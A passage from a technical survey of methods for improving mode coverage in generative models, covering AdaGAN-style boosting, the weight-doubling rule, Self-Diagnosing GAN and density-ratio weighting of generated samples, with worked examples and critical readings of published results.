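(1 − min(2, γ_Q/c\*) γ_P / (2(1 + Γ)))^T

times K₀, where Γ limits that underestimate. With Γ near 0, the example gets a guaranteed reduction of 3% per round.

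These rates are a poor guide to how many rounds a real task takes, and they matter mainly because their conditions are weak. AdaGAN's guarantee requires each new GAN to come very close to its target, while here the classifier only has to be somewhat better than chance. The classifier can't keep a fixed minimum advantage over chance indefinitely, though, because as the model approaches the data, no classifier can tell them apart.

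Cranko and Nock reran AdaGAN's test on eight Gaussians in the plane. Both methods came close to the correct likelihood, and Cranko and Nock's was well ahead in the early rounds with a much smaller network. After round four their method began to overfit, and its results varied widely from run to run while AdaGAN's stayed steady. They suspect the step size is the cause, since they kept α at ½ while AdaGAN's β shrinks as 1/t. Their networks' outputs were also unbounded, so the theorems did not strictly apply. They sampled with a random walk, which is easy in two dimensions, and left high dimensions as an open problem.

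The idea has worked best on tabular data. Bravo (2024), in *NRGBoost*, replaces the neural discriminator with decision trees, which split the space into boxes. The ratio r in each box is the share of real examples that fall in it divided by the share of generated ones. The update multiplies the density by e^(α(r − 1)) instead of r^α. The two factors are almost the same for r near 1, but for r = 19 and α = 0.1 they are 6.0 and 1.3 respectively. Because this makes large ratios dangerous, Bravo rejects any split that would create a box with a ratio above 2. This kind of cap worked best of all the regularisers Bravo tried.

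Bravo then trained a strong classifier to separate real rows from generated ones. On five of seven datasets, NRGBoost's rows were harder to detect than those of any other model tested, including TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables. On forest-cover records, the classifier's AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.72 for NRGBoost and 0.92 for TabDDPM. Sampling from NRGBoost is still slow and approximate, which matters less for someone who generates a table only once.

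### Doubling the weight of thinly covered examples

*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) uses a much simpler rule. Every example starts with the same weight. After each round, the algorithm doubles the weight of every example x for which the latest model's density is below δ p(x), and leaves the other weights unchanged. At the end, it mixes all the models in equal shares. Here δ is a threshold, unrelated to the earlier δ for the share of missing data.

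The condition q(x) < δ p(x) is the same as r(x) > 1/δ, so with δ = ¼ the rule doubles an example's weight if r is above 4. In the ten-picture example, only the two giraffes qualify. Their total weight is then 4 against 8 for the rest, which gives them 33% of the next training run, and the effective sample size is 9. In the three-kinds example, the rule changes nothing, because the model makes a quarter of the giraffes it should, so their r is exactly 4 and not above it.

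Ratios of 5 and 5,000 have the same effect under this rule, so it tolerates errors in large ratios even better than AdaGAN does. It only requires the estimated ratio to be on the correct side of one threshold, which in the first round, with δ = ¼, corresponds to D = 0.8.

The weights can also grow much faster than AdaGAN's. Take the 50,000 photographs of which 1% are giraffes, and suppose that every model so far has missed them:

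| Round | Giraffes' share, AdaGAN with β = 1/t | Giraffes' share, doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 7% |
| 6 | 6% | 24% |
| 8 | 8% | 56% |

The giraffes' share stops growing once a model learns to draw them. If their share rises so far that a model starts to neglect the other animals, examples of those animals also double in weight.

#### Correcting for weighted data

Unlike AdaGAN, Zhong and colleagues compare only the latest model with its own training data, so if that model is a GAN they can reuse its discriminator. But that discriminator has seen the *weighted* data, and D/(1 − D) is the ratio of the weighted data to the model. To get back to the original data, divide by how much the weighting has inflated the example:

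r_i = D_i/(1 − D_i) × 1/(N w_i),

where w_i is the probability of drawing example i in that round and N is the number of examples.

In the second round of the ten-picture example, each giraffe has w = 2/12, so N w = 1.67. Giraffes made up 33% of the new model's weighted training data. If the model makes 6% giraffes, a perfect discriminator gives D = 0.85 and an uncorrected ratio of 5.6, which is above 4 and would double the giraffes' weights again. Dividing by N w gives 3.3, which matches the ratio of the original 20% to 6%, so the weights stay as they are. Without the correction, the error grows with every doubling.

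Reusing the discriminator also has the problems described in the section on checking it. If it has memorised the training set and gives every example a D near 1, the rule roughly doubles every weight, so the next model trains on nearly the same distribution as the last one.

### How a small divergence can hide a missing mode

Zhong and colleagues reject AdaGAN's goal of reducing an f-divergence. An f-divergence is an average over the whole distribution, so it can be low even when the model misses a rare part of the data. In their one-dimensional example, 90% of the data come from a Gaussian centred at 0, 5% from one at 10 and 5% from one at −10, all with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single Gaussian at 0. The total variation distance is 0.1 and KL(q‖p) is 0.105. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.036, less than half the 0.096 for the model with too few giraffes. Yet the two side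 clusters hold a tenth of the data, and only about one in a billion of the model's samples lands in them.

KL(p‖q) does reveal the problem here, with a value of about 4.6, so they give another example where KL(p‖q) fails. It has 98% of the data in the middle and 1% on each side. The trainer can choose only between a single Gaussian at 0, as before, and a model that puts 34%, 33% and 33% in the three clusters. KL(p‖q) is 0.89 for the first and 0.97 for the second, so maximum likelihood picks the model that omits the side clusters. The example is artificial, but any family of models has limits, and the same trade-off can arise within them.

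Their alternative is pointwise coverage. A model covers the data with constant ψ if q(x) ≥ ψ p(x) for every x, or equivalently if r never exceeds 1/ψ. In the second example, the single Gaussian has a ψ of about 10⁻⁷, and the other model has about ⅓. However, coverage only bounds q from below, so it allows the model with ψ = ⅓ to produce the side clusters 33 times as often as it should.

AdaGAN's ideal new model leaves every kind of example with at least a fraction λ of its share in the data, and no other new model can raise that minimum. If the new models were perfect, AdaGAN's target would therefore also be the best one for pointwise coverage. The choice between the two methods depends on what happens when a model falls short of its target.

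#### The game argument

Zhong and colleagues show that a mixture of mediocre generators can still cover the whole data distribution. They imagine a game in which Alice picks a generator, Bob picks a data point x, and Alice wins if her generator's density at x is at least δ p(x).

Suppose Bob moves first and commits to a probability distribution over points. Alice then trains a generator on that distribution. The only assumption is that she can always get within a total variation distance γ of it. Bob's own density is below δp on at most a share δ of his choices. Elsewhere, her generator's density is below δp on at most a further share γ + δ of his choices. So Alice wins with probability at least 1 − 2δ − γ, which is 0.4 when δ = ¼ and γ = 0.1.

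By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter if both players may randomise. Alice can therefore choose generators at random in a way that wins at least 40% of the time against *every* point x. The resulting mixture of generators gives each x at least 0.4 × ¼ = 0.1 times its density in the data.

The doubling rule finds such a mixture. After each round, Bob doubles the weight of the points where Alice has just failed, and she trains again. To prove that this works, suppose her model misses a share ε of the weight in each round. The total weight then grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε per round. If the models kept missing a group of examples, that group's weight would double every round and soon exceed the total, which is impossible. The models must therefore cover each group in a good fraction of the rounds.

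#### The best threshold

The resulting guarantee is that the mixture covers a group of examples with a constant of at least

(1 − (γ + 2δ)/ln 2 − η) δ.

Here η is log₂(1/P)/T, for a group that makes up a share P of the data and for T rounds. Zhong and colleagues say that for γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01 the best δ is about ¼, which would guarantee ψ of at least 1/30. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives something else:

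δ = ((1 − η) ln 2 − γ)/4 = (0.686 − 0.1)/4 ≈ 0.147.

Their appendix contains this formula. The ¼ comes from the game's simpler bound, (1 − 2δ − γ)δ, with γ set to 0. The guarantee is about 1/16 at δ = 0.147 and 1/32 at δ = ¼, so the recomputed threshold roughly doubles the guarantee. Using that threshold means doubling an example's weight when r is above 6.8 instead of 4.

Reaching an η of 0.01 also takes many rounds, 664 for a kind that makes up 1% of the data. Zhong and colleagues are right that the necessary number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but the constant in front is large, and the guarantee is much weaker with a few dozen models.

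### The rare-digit test

AdaGAN and the doubling rule each covered every cluster in two rounds on AdaGAN's own benchmark of ten Gaussians. Zhong and colleagues then tried harder tasks. On 20 clusters along a spiral, AdaGAN covered 14 and the doubling rule covered all of them. On a grid of 441 clusters with one more far away, AdaGAN never covered the distant one. They report that 25 rounds of AdaGAN took 437 minutes and still missed clusters, while 9 rounds of doubling took 134 minutes. Each round took about as long with either method (17 and 15 minutes), so doubling was faster because it needed fewer rounds.

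Their main test mixes 100 handwritten 1s into 60,000 small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. AdaGAN, the doubling rule and MGAN, which trains many generators at once, each got 30 generators of the same design. The single GAN in the comparison had about as many parameters as all 30 together. Each method produced 900,000 pictures, and a classifier counted the 1s:

| Method | Pictures classified as 1 | Share of the correct number | Classifier's average confidence |
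|---|---|---|---|
| Data (expected) | about 1,500 | 100% | – |
| Single GAN | 13 | 0.9% | 0.49 |
| MGAN | collapsed | – | – |
| AdaGAN | 60 | 4% | 0.45 |
| Doubling | 289 | 19% | 0.68 |

The doubling rule generated nearly five times as many 1s as AdaGAN, but still less than a fifth of the number needed to match the data. The real gap between the two methods is probably wider, since Zhong and colleagues found that the images counted as 1s from AdaGAN and the single GAN didn't look like 1s. With 30 rounds, γ = 0.1 and the best δ for this case, their theorem guarantees only 2.6% of the number needed.

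The 1s began with 0.17% of the total weight and peaked at around 0.5%, only three times as much, so fast growth of the weights does not explain the result. With β = 1/t and a discriminator that detected the missing 1s, AdaGAN's rule would have raised their weight above that level by round four and to 5% by round 30. AdaGAN therefore probably failed because of its discriminator, which had to detect 100 pictures of 1s among 60,100, rather than its weight formula. This is a guess, since Zhong and colleagues don't report AdaGAN's weights for the 1s.

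In a follow-up, Zhong and colleagues trained one ordinary GAN on the same clothing pictures with 300 1s instead of 100. About 42 of its 100,000 samples were 1s, or 380 per 900,000, which is more than the 30-model mixture produced. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 300 different 1s give a network more information than 100 of them drawn three times as often. Still, oversampling a single known rare class in one model is worth trying before training 30.

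The doubling rule also kept the ten kinds of clothing closer to equal shares than AdaGAN did. All these numbers come from the rule's inventors, who ran the competing methods themselves, and the generators were small even for 2019.

### Boosting since 2024

Recent work on training models in sequence mainly covers cases where a target density is available, which removes the need to estimate a ratio from samples. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) applies the idea to generative flow networks, which build objects such as molecules step by step and should produce each one with probability proportional to a given reward. These networks tend to concentrate on the first high-reward objects they find, and their training then collects still more data there. Each new network learns to put probability where the earlier ones have left too little. The first and second additions found further modes, and later ones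 learned to contribute almost nothing. An unnecessary round therefore does little damage, whereas under equal mixing a bad tenth model spoils a tenth of the samples.

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) studies ensembles that merge the scores of several diffusion models during sampling, and reports that doing this directly does not straightforwardly improve the samples. These ensembles don't reweight the data, so they don't test boosting, but the result does suggest that extra models need a specific role.

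*Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) trains one network to act as several specialists. It argues that researchers have improved sample quality while giving little attention to coverage. An ordinary flow model predicts a single average from each partly generated sample, but the new method makes several predictions and lets them cover different outcomes. In a small example with two modes, the method reached both in four steps, with only 0.41% of its samples outside the data. It can be applied to an already trained image model with light extra training, so it avoids the sequence of full training runs that AdaGAN and its rivals require.

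## Reweighting real examples within a single training run

AdaGAN and the doubling rule train a new model for every correction. In *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) train a single GAN and, in the last part of the run, change how often it trains on each real image. On CIFAR-10, this increased training time by 16%, from 4 hours 51 minutes to 5 hours 38 minutes.

The method has three phases:

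1. Train the GAN as usual for 80% of the planned steps. During the last 5,000 of these, run the current discriminator on every training image once every 100 steps and record log r. This gives 50 readings per image.
2. Turn each image's readings into a score, and the scores into probabilities. Train the same GAN for the remaining steps, drawing real images with those probabilities.
3. After training, generate images and discard some of them, with a probability that depends on the ratio, so that the rest follow the original data more closely.

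AdaGAN's second model doesn't need to generate cats, because the first model still does. Here a single generator has to produce everything, so its target should be the original data. Phase 2 deliberately and temporarily distorts that target, and phase 3 is meant to reverse the distortion.

### From readings to weights

A single discriminator estimate of an image's density ratio r is too noisy to use. When Lee and colleagues recorded estimates for CIFAR-10 images 100 times between steps 30,000 and 40,000, both the values and the images' ranking fluctuated. On CelebA, the variance of an image's log r estimates averaged about 0.18, a standard deviation of 0.43. An image with a true ratio of 1 could easily get an estimate of 0.65 or 1.5.

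Averaging 50 independent readings would cut that noise to about 0.06. Readings taken 100 steps apart from the same network are not independent, so the real reduction is smaller. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the readings share, such as those that arise when the discriminator has memorised the training set.

Lee and colleagues compute the mean m and the variance v of each image's readings (LDRM and LDRV in the paper) and combine them:

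score = m + k√v.

The constant k is 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CelebA and 3 for a set of high-quality face photographs. The method then raises every score below 0.01 to 0.01, caps scores at 50 times the smallest one, and draws images in proportion to their adjusted scores.

Here is the rule for the ten pictures used earlier, with no variance:

| Picture | D | log r | Score after both limits | Probability of each |
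|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe (2 pictures) | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.50 | 0.463 |
| Cat or dog (8 pictures) | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The giraffes get 93% of the draws, compared with 39% under AdaGAN at β = ½ and 85% when weighting by r. The effective sample size is 2.3. When the smallest score is 0.01, the upper limit is 0.5, which corresponds to D = 0.62, so a picture with D = 0.62 gets the same weight as one with D = 0.95.

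The variance term changes this a great deal, even if the variance is the same for every picture and so carries no information. Adding the same amount to all the scores makes them more equal. The second column below shows the giraffes' share of the draws if every picture's readings have a standard deviation of 0.43. The other two are the FIDs from the search over k that Lee and colleagues ran:

| k | Giraffes' share | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, CelebA |
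|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93% | 19.23 | 7.27 |
| 1 | 79% | 20.58 | 6.52 |
| 3 | 49% | 23.45 | 6.73 |
| 5 | 39% | 24.44 | 6.37 |
| 7 | 35% | 20.43 | 6.41 |

A larger k may have helped on CelebA only because it flattened the weights. Adding a constant instead of the variance would test whether the variance itself helps, but the paper doesn't try this.

### What the mean and the variance detect

The mean is easier to justify because it estimates log r averaged over recent versions of the generator. Lee and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 Gaussians with 400 points each. It was high for the Gaussians that the GAN failed to produce, and it was also higher for those with only a few good generated samples than for the rest.

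For the variance they offer what they call heuristic arguments. The last layer of a discriminator multiplies a list of features φ by a list of parameters θ, and the result is the log-ratio. If the earlier layers stay fixed, training the last layer is ordinary logistic regression. With a bell-curve prior of variance s₀ on each parameter, the remaining uncertainty about θ has approximately the covariance matrix

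S = (Σ D(1 − D) φφᵀ + I/s₀)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all real and generated training examples. The variance of an image's log-ratio is then φᵀSφ. (The paper gets there through several Taylor expansions, but the log-ratio is linear in θ, so the result follows at once.) An image whose features few other examples share gets little from the sum, so its variance is large.

A small case shows what this formula responds to. Suppose that each kind of picture has a feature of its own with value 1, that s₀ = 1, and that the discriminator trains on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures:

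| Kind | Share of data | Share of samples | Fitted log-ratio | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, modelled correctly | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Rare, modelled correctly | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Rare, missing | 1% | 0% | 3.4 | 0.24 |

The variance is 50 times higher for a rare kind than for a common one, even if the model produces both in the right amounts. With k = 5, the rare kind would appear seven times as often in phase 2 as its share of the data warrants. High variance therefore indicates rarity, and using it helps only to the extent that GANs do badly on rare kinds, which they usually do. In the paper's tests, generated images covered a smaller fraction of the rare group than of the common one, and the gap widened as the rare group became rarer.

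S describes how uncertain θ is given one fixed dataset, whereas the recorded readings vary because the generator and earlier layers change and each update uses a different batch. These two kinds of variation may not correlate, so the argument is incomplete and the evidence has to come from measurements.

The results are mixed. On digits in two colours, 90% of them red, the average variance was 0.186 for green digits and 0.077 for red ones. In a set of 90% digits and 10% clothing pictures, it was 0.115 for clothing and 0.082 for digits, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs. On CelebA, it was 0.357 for images of people with hats and 0.177 for those without, but images of people with pale skin, which are also rare, had almost the same variance as the rest.

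Lee and colleagues also trained with each statistic alone. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 19.80 with the mean only, 20.08 with the variance only and 19.66 with both, differences no larger than the spread between runs. On CelebA, the FIDs were 7.46, 7.08 and 6.70, against 7.12 for the plain GAN, with a spread of about 0.6 to 0.75. Lee and colleagues conclude that both statistics are necessary, but these results are also compatible with either one being enough.

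### Undoing the weights

In the ten-picture example, a generator that learned the weighted data perfectly would produce giraffes 93% of the time. Lee and colleagues correct this with rejection sampling, which keeps each generated picture with probability r(x)/M, where M is the largest ratio.

This requires the ratio of the original data to the model, which the GAN's own discriminator can't estimate after training on weighted data. The doubling rule corrects for this by dividing by the example's weight, but generated images have no weight. Lee and colleagues therefore copy the discriminator at the start of phase 2 and train the copy on the same generated images but with real images drawn uniformly.

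A perfect copy would give giraffes a ratio of 0.2/0.926 = 0.216 and the other pictures 0.8/0.074 = 10.8. Rejection sampling then keeps every cat and dog and 2% of the giraffes, which discards about ten pictures in eleven and brings giraffes back to 20% of those kept.

In practice, exact rejection keeps too few images, so Azadi and colleagues soften it. They convert the acceptance probability to log-odds, subtract a constant γ, and convert the result back. Lee and colleagues set γ to the 80th percentile of the log-odds so that a typical batch yields a usable number of images. The softened rule is less accurate. In the ten-picture example, it would keep half the giraffes instead of 2%, and giraffes would still make up 86% of the output.

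The example is extreme, because a real generator moves only part of the way towards the weighted data in phase 2. But it shows that the softened correction can't be relied on to restore the original proportions after strong weighting. Anyone who needs correct proportions can either use the exact rule and accept the waste, or count known groups in the final output.

Rejection sampling alone can't replace phase 2 because it can only discard samples the generator makes. On a grid of 25 Gaussians, Azadi and colleagues raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90%, but the average number of Gaussians found stayed at 24.8.

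### Results

The main tests used SNGAN, an image GAN that keeps its discriminator stable by limiting how much each layer can amplify its input. It trained for 50,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 75,000 on CelebA, and the figures below are averages of three runs. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to some real image in a feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated one. The table also includes GOLD and top-k training, two methods that use the discriminator's scores on generated images.

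| Method | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, CelebA | Precision, CelebA | Recall, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 26.90 | 7.12 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Rejection sampling only | 24.54 | 7.04 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GOLD | 28.86 | 7.31 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| GOLD and rejection sampling | 24.65 | 6.97 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Top-k | 24.45 | 7.35 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Top-k and rejection sampling | 23.92 | 7.35 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
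| Self-Diagnosing GAN | 19.66 | 6.70 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is solid. It is many times the spread between runs, and rejection sampling alone accounts for only a third of it. It is also larger than the gain from training longer, since a plain GAN trained for 100,000 steps reached 22.43. Choosing k by this same score inflates the gain slightly, but every k in the search beat the plain GAN on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, the improvement of 0.42 is smaller than the standard deviation of the method's runs, 0.69.

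Starting phase 2 earlier worked better on CIFAR-10. With the published setting, where phase 1 takes 80% of the steps, the FID was 19.66. It fell to 16.72 when phase 1 took 40% of the steps and to 17.56 when it took 20%. On CelebA, the starting point made no clear difference.

Lee and colleagues also tried StyleGAN2, a much larger GAN, on face photographs of 256 × 256 pixels. They trained it for 250,000 steps, 200,000 of them in phase 1. The average FID fell from 14.07 for the plain model to 11.89 with the new method, but each average comes from only two runs. The plain model's standard deviation was 3.07, so its better run must have scored about as well as the new method's average, or better. The new method's standard deviation was only 0.21, and its main benefit may have been avoiding a bad run.

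#### Rare groups

Self-Diagnosing GAN's clearest success was on coloured digits. Lee and colleagues made 99% of 60,000 digits red and 1% green, then measured how well each GAN had learned the green ones. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on each GAN's output and recorded the autoencoder's error on real green digits. The error was 0.838 for the plain GAN, between 0.81 and 0.84 for four rival methods, and 0.224 for Self-Diagnosing GAN, the only one to produce green digits. When 5% of the digits were green, every method produced some, and the error was 0.236 for the plain GAN and 0.204 for Self-Diagnosing GAN.

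The size of the weights probably explains much of this. The limits allow some images to be drawn 50 times as often as others, so green digits could make up to a third of the draws in phase 2. AdaGAN with equal shares would have raised them from 1% to 2% in its second round.

On CelebA the weights were much flatter. The third column below is calculated from the average scores that the paper reports for images with and without each attribute, assuming that the limits didn't come into play:

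| Attribute | Share of training images | Share of draws in phase 2 | Share of plain GAN's samples | Share of full method's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 4.8% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 8.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Bald | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.68% | 0.84% |
| Moustache | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| Pale skin | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.35% | 0.45% |

Every attribute became more common but remained rarer than in the data. The increase was clear for hats and eyeglasses but within the noise for baldness. The absolute shares are less reliable than the comparison, because Lee and colleagues counted attributes with classifiers that were at least 95% accurate, and a classifier that never detected a moustache would be 96% accurate.

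Among the StyleGAN2 faces, the share that a classifier labelled Indian rose from 0.81% to 1.16% (2.08% in the data). The share labelled Black stayed at 3.0% (4.8% in the data).

#### What it costs

Precision on CelebA fell from 0.68 to 0.64 while recall rose from 0.44 to 0.48, so the GAN's images were more varied but more of them were bad. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They also compared the generated images separately with the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that had the highest scores and the 5,000 that had the lowest. FID improved from 94.64 to 77.28 against the high-scoring images but worsened from 22.43 to 33.98 against the low-scoring ones, which are the typical images.

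Part of that worsening is harmless, because a model that covers all the data will look less like any one subset of it. Even a perfect model wouldn't score zero here. But the fall in precision suggests that some of the worsening is a loss of quality.

### Whether the ratios need to be exact

A hinge-loss discriminator gives no density ratio, since its ideal output depends only on whether r is above or below 1. Lee and colleagues still put its raw outputs into the same formula for the score. The FID fell from 21.99 to 18.74 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 for both, and from 6.66 to 5.98 on CelebA, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.15. The CelebA result is more convincing because the drop is larger relative to the standard deviations, and 5.98 is the paper's best FID on that dataset.

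Averaging over time may explain this. Suppose a hinge discriminator really did output 1 for underproduced images and −1 for the rest. As the generator changes, an image could be underproduced at 40 of the 50 readings and overproduced at 10, giving a mean of 0.6. The mean would then measure how often the generator underproduces the image. An image underproduced at every reading would score 1 whether its density ratio was 1.5 or 100.

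The discriminator trained with the ordinary loss doesn't seem to have given accurate ratios either. If the counts in the table are right, the plain GAN generates moustaches 26 times too rarely, so the average of log r over real faces with moustaches must be at least log 26 = 3.3. The published averages for the score (2.70) and the variance (0.242) imply that the discriminator's mean estimate of log r was roughly 2.70 − 5 × 0.49 = 0.24. The actual mean estimate is somewhat higher, because the average standard deviation is below 0.49, but it is unlikely to be ten times higher. Either the discriminator greatly underestimated the shortage or the classifier missed many generated moustaches.

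So phase 2 probably needs only a rough ranking of the images, with underproduced ones near the top. The formula for the score also suggests this, since it uses the log of the ratio, cuts it off at both ends and adds a term whose size the trainer tunes. Phase 3 needs more accurate ratios, because exact rejection sampling reproduces the data only if the ratios are right, and an error in a group's ratio becomes an error in that group's share of the output. For a hinge-loss GAN, it is safer to estimate the ratios for rejection with the extra logistic layer that Azadi and colleagues used.

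### The two baselines

*Mining GOLD Samples for Conditional GANs* (Mo, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced GOLD, which estimates a log-ratio for each *generated* image and uses it as a weight in the discriminator's loss during the second half of training. GOLD is meant for GANs that generate images of a requested class, and its log-ratio includes a term for whether the image shows the right class. Lee and colleagues' GANs had no classes, so they dropped that term and tested GOLD outside its intended setting.

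GOLD helped somewhat in its own setting. Mo and colleagues trained a classifier on generated images and tested it on real ones. GOLD raised the classifier's accuracy from about 74% to 77% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 36.8% to 37.1% on CIFAR-10.

The loss as printed multiplies log D on a generated image by the estimated log-ratio, and the discriminator minimises the product. A positive log-ratio pushes D down, as in ordinary training, but a negative one pushes D up, although the loss is meant to suppress overproduced images. Leaving the class term aside, both cases drive the log-ratio towards zero, however good or bad the generator is. The paper reports that the log-ratios of generated images converged to zero under this loss, but the loss would cause that by itself.

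*Top-k Training of GANs* (Sinha, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler method, leaving the generated images with the lowest discriminator scores out of each generator update. Training starts with the full batch and gradually uses fewer images, down to a minimum of 75% of the batch in a test on Gaussians. In that test, updates based on the worst-scoring samples tended to push samples away from the nearest Gaussian. With 100 Gaussians, leaving those samples out raised the share of good samples from 40% to 55% and the share of Gaussians found from 95% to 100%.

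Neither top-k nor GOLD uses the scores of real images, so neither can emphasise a kind of image that the generator never makes. With top-k, the generator still covered the last few Gaussians, perhaps because better updates improved it everywhere. Neither method made any difference on the 1% of green digits.

### Later versions

Later researchers have mostly still emphasized rare images in training and rejected some generated images afterwards, but have changed how they find the rare images. *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* (Nam, Mo and colleagues, 2022) is about GANs that generate images by class. When such a GAN generates blond people, for example, almost all of them are women, a higher proportion than in the training data.

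Nam and colleagues noticed that a separately trained hair-colour classifier had more trouble with generated blond men than with blond women. An image at the 20th percentile of difficulty among the men was at about the 70th among all blond people. They therefore add a small term to the generator's loss that rewards images the classifier gets wrong. They then apply rejection sampling, because the extra term distorts the distribution as weighted data does. They report better image quality and more minority images than class-by-class versions of earlier methods. Their approach needs labels, but it doesn't depend on the discriminator's outputs during training.

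Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues (2024), in *Bt-GAN*, apply the three phases to hospital records, where the rare groups are groups of patients. They measure how well the GAN represents each group after the first phase, then train on weighted data. As described, their rejection step uses the discriminator from the first phase, which compared the data with the generator as it was before the weighted training. In the ten-picture example, that discriminator would still give giraffes a ratio of 19 and the rest 0.82, so rejection would raise the giraffes from 93% of the output to more than 99%. Lee and colleagues avoid this by training their copied discriminator throughout phase 2. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues report better accuracy and fairness in models trained on the synthetic records, but they also add a fairness penalty to the loss, so the gain can't be attributed to the weighting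 alone.

Diffusion models allow other approaches. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024) steers a trained model towards rare images during sampling, so it needs no weighted training. One of its baselines guides sampling with a classifier trained on baldness, eyeglasses, moustaches and hats in CelebA. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* still weights the training data, but it estimates the ratio between two sets of real images, a biased one and a reference one. Neither set changes during training, so the discriminator's target is fixed and its estimates don't fluctuate as the generator changes.

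## Weighting generated examples instead of real ones

AdaGAN, the doubling rule and Self-Diagnosing GAN all weight real examples, which focuses the next round or phase of training on what the model lacks. GOLD instead weights the model's own samples in the discriminator's loss, and Song and Ermon weight them in both networks' updates. Since q(x)r(x) = p(x), generated examples with weights r can stand in for real data, but only for the kinds of example the model produces.

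To see the limit, add zebras to the running example and suppose that the model never draws one. The fifth column below is the next training set under AdaGAN's rule with β = ½. The last column is what a generated set looks like after weighting by r and rescaling:

| Kind | Data, p | Model, q | r = p/q | Weighted real examples | Weighted generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 40% | 40% | 1 | 27% | 50% |
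| Giraffes | 30% | 10% | 3 | 40% | 37.5% |
| Cats | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Zebras | 20% | 0% | infinite | 33% | 0% |

AdaGAN's weights raise zebras from a fifth of the data to a third of the next training set, but weighting generated examples can't add zebras because the generated set contains none. Weighting does restore the correct proportions of 4 to 3 to 1 among the other three kinds. The average of r over the model's samples is 0.8 because a fifth of the data is missing from them, but rescaling the weights to add up to one hides this. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, here from 10,000 generated examples to about 4,850.

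### Generated data as a substitute for real data

Grover and colleagues call the method likelihood-free importance weighting, because it needs samples from the model but no formula for its density. To estimate the average of some quantity g over the real data, draw T samples from the model and compute

(1/T) Σ r̂(x_i) g(x_i).

With exact ratios, this estimate is correct on average, provided that g is zero for every example that occurs in the data but that the model never generates. In the example, it gives the right share of giraffes, 0.1 × 3 = 30%, but it would get the average number of stripes wrong because the data include striped animals that the model never generates.

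Artifacts in generated images can make the classifier very confident and push many weights close to zero, so Grover and colleagues propose three changes to the estimate:

- Self-normalising divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
- Flattening replaces r̂ with r̂^α. At α = 0 there is no correction, and at α = 1 the full one.
- Clipping raises every weight below some floor to that floor. Elsewhere the word usually means a cap on large weights, and a floor does nothing about those.

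They compared the variants by estimating the averages of 2,048 image features over CIFAR-10's test set from 10,000 generated images. One model was SNGAN and the other PixelCNN++, which draws a picture pixel by pixel. These are the mean squared errors:

| Weights | PixelCNN++ | SNGAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0116 | 0.0026 |
| r̂ | 0.0257 | 0.0015 |
| r̂, self-normalised | 0.0046 | 0.0016 |
| r̂^0.25 | 0.0175 | 0.0011 |
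| r̂^0.5 | 0.0335 | 0.0017 |
| r̂ with a floor of 1 | 0.0340 | 0.0170 |

Self-normalising is the only variant with nothing to tune that clearly beat no weighting on both models. On PixelCNN++, the plain ratios did worse than no weighting, probably because they didn't average 1, which scales every estimated feature by the same factor. Flattening and clipping inherently cause the same problem. In the four-kind example, the average weight is 0.8 with r, 0.797 with √r, and 1.2 with a floor of 1. Rescaling the weights after flattening them therefore makes sense. Grover and colleagues allow for this combination, but this comparison doesn't include it.

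Grover and colleagues also used self-normalised weights when scoring the models' samples. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) fell from 58.70 to 55.83 for PixelCNN++ and from 20.40 to 17.29 for SNGAN. Real images scored against other real images got 5.20, so the weighted samples were still far from the data. Grover and colleagues take such a gap as a sign that the classifier is too weak or that the model fails to cover the data.

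#### Adding generated examples to a training set

Their test of data augmentation used Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and 20 examples of each. They trained a GAN to produce variations on a given character, then trained a classifier on real characters, generated ones or both. In the weighted versions, they multiplied each generated character's loss by its density ratio. The standard errors over five runs were between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

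| Classifier's training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real only | 66.0% |
| Generated only | 44.3% |
| Generated only, weighted | 44.8% |
| Real and generated | 66.0% |
| Real and generated, weighted | 68.2% |

Adding unweighted generated characters to the real ones didn't improve the classifier. Adding weighted ones improved it by about two points, several times the standard error. When the classifier was trained only on generated data, weighting improved it by half a point, which is within the noise. That fits the four-kind example, because reweighting can't supply whatever the GAN fails to produce, whereas the real characters can.

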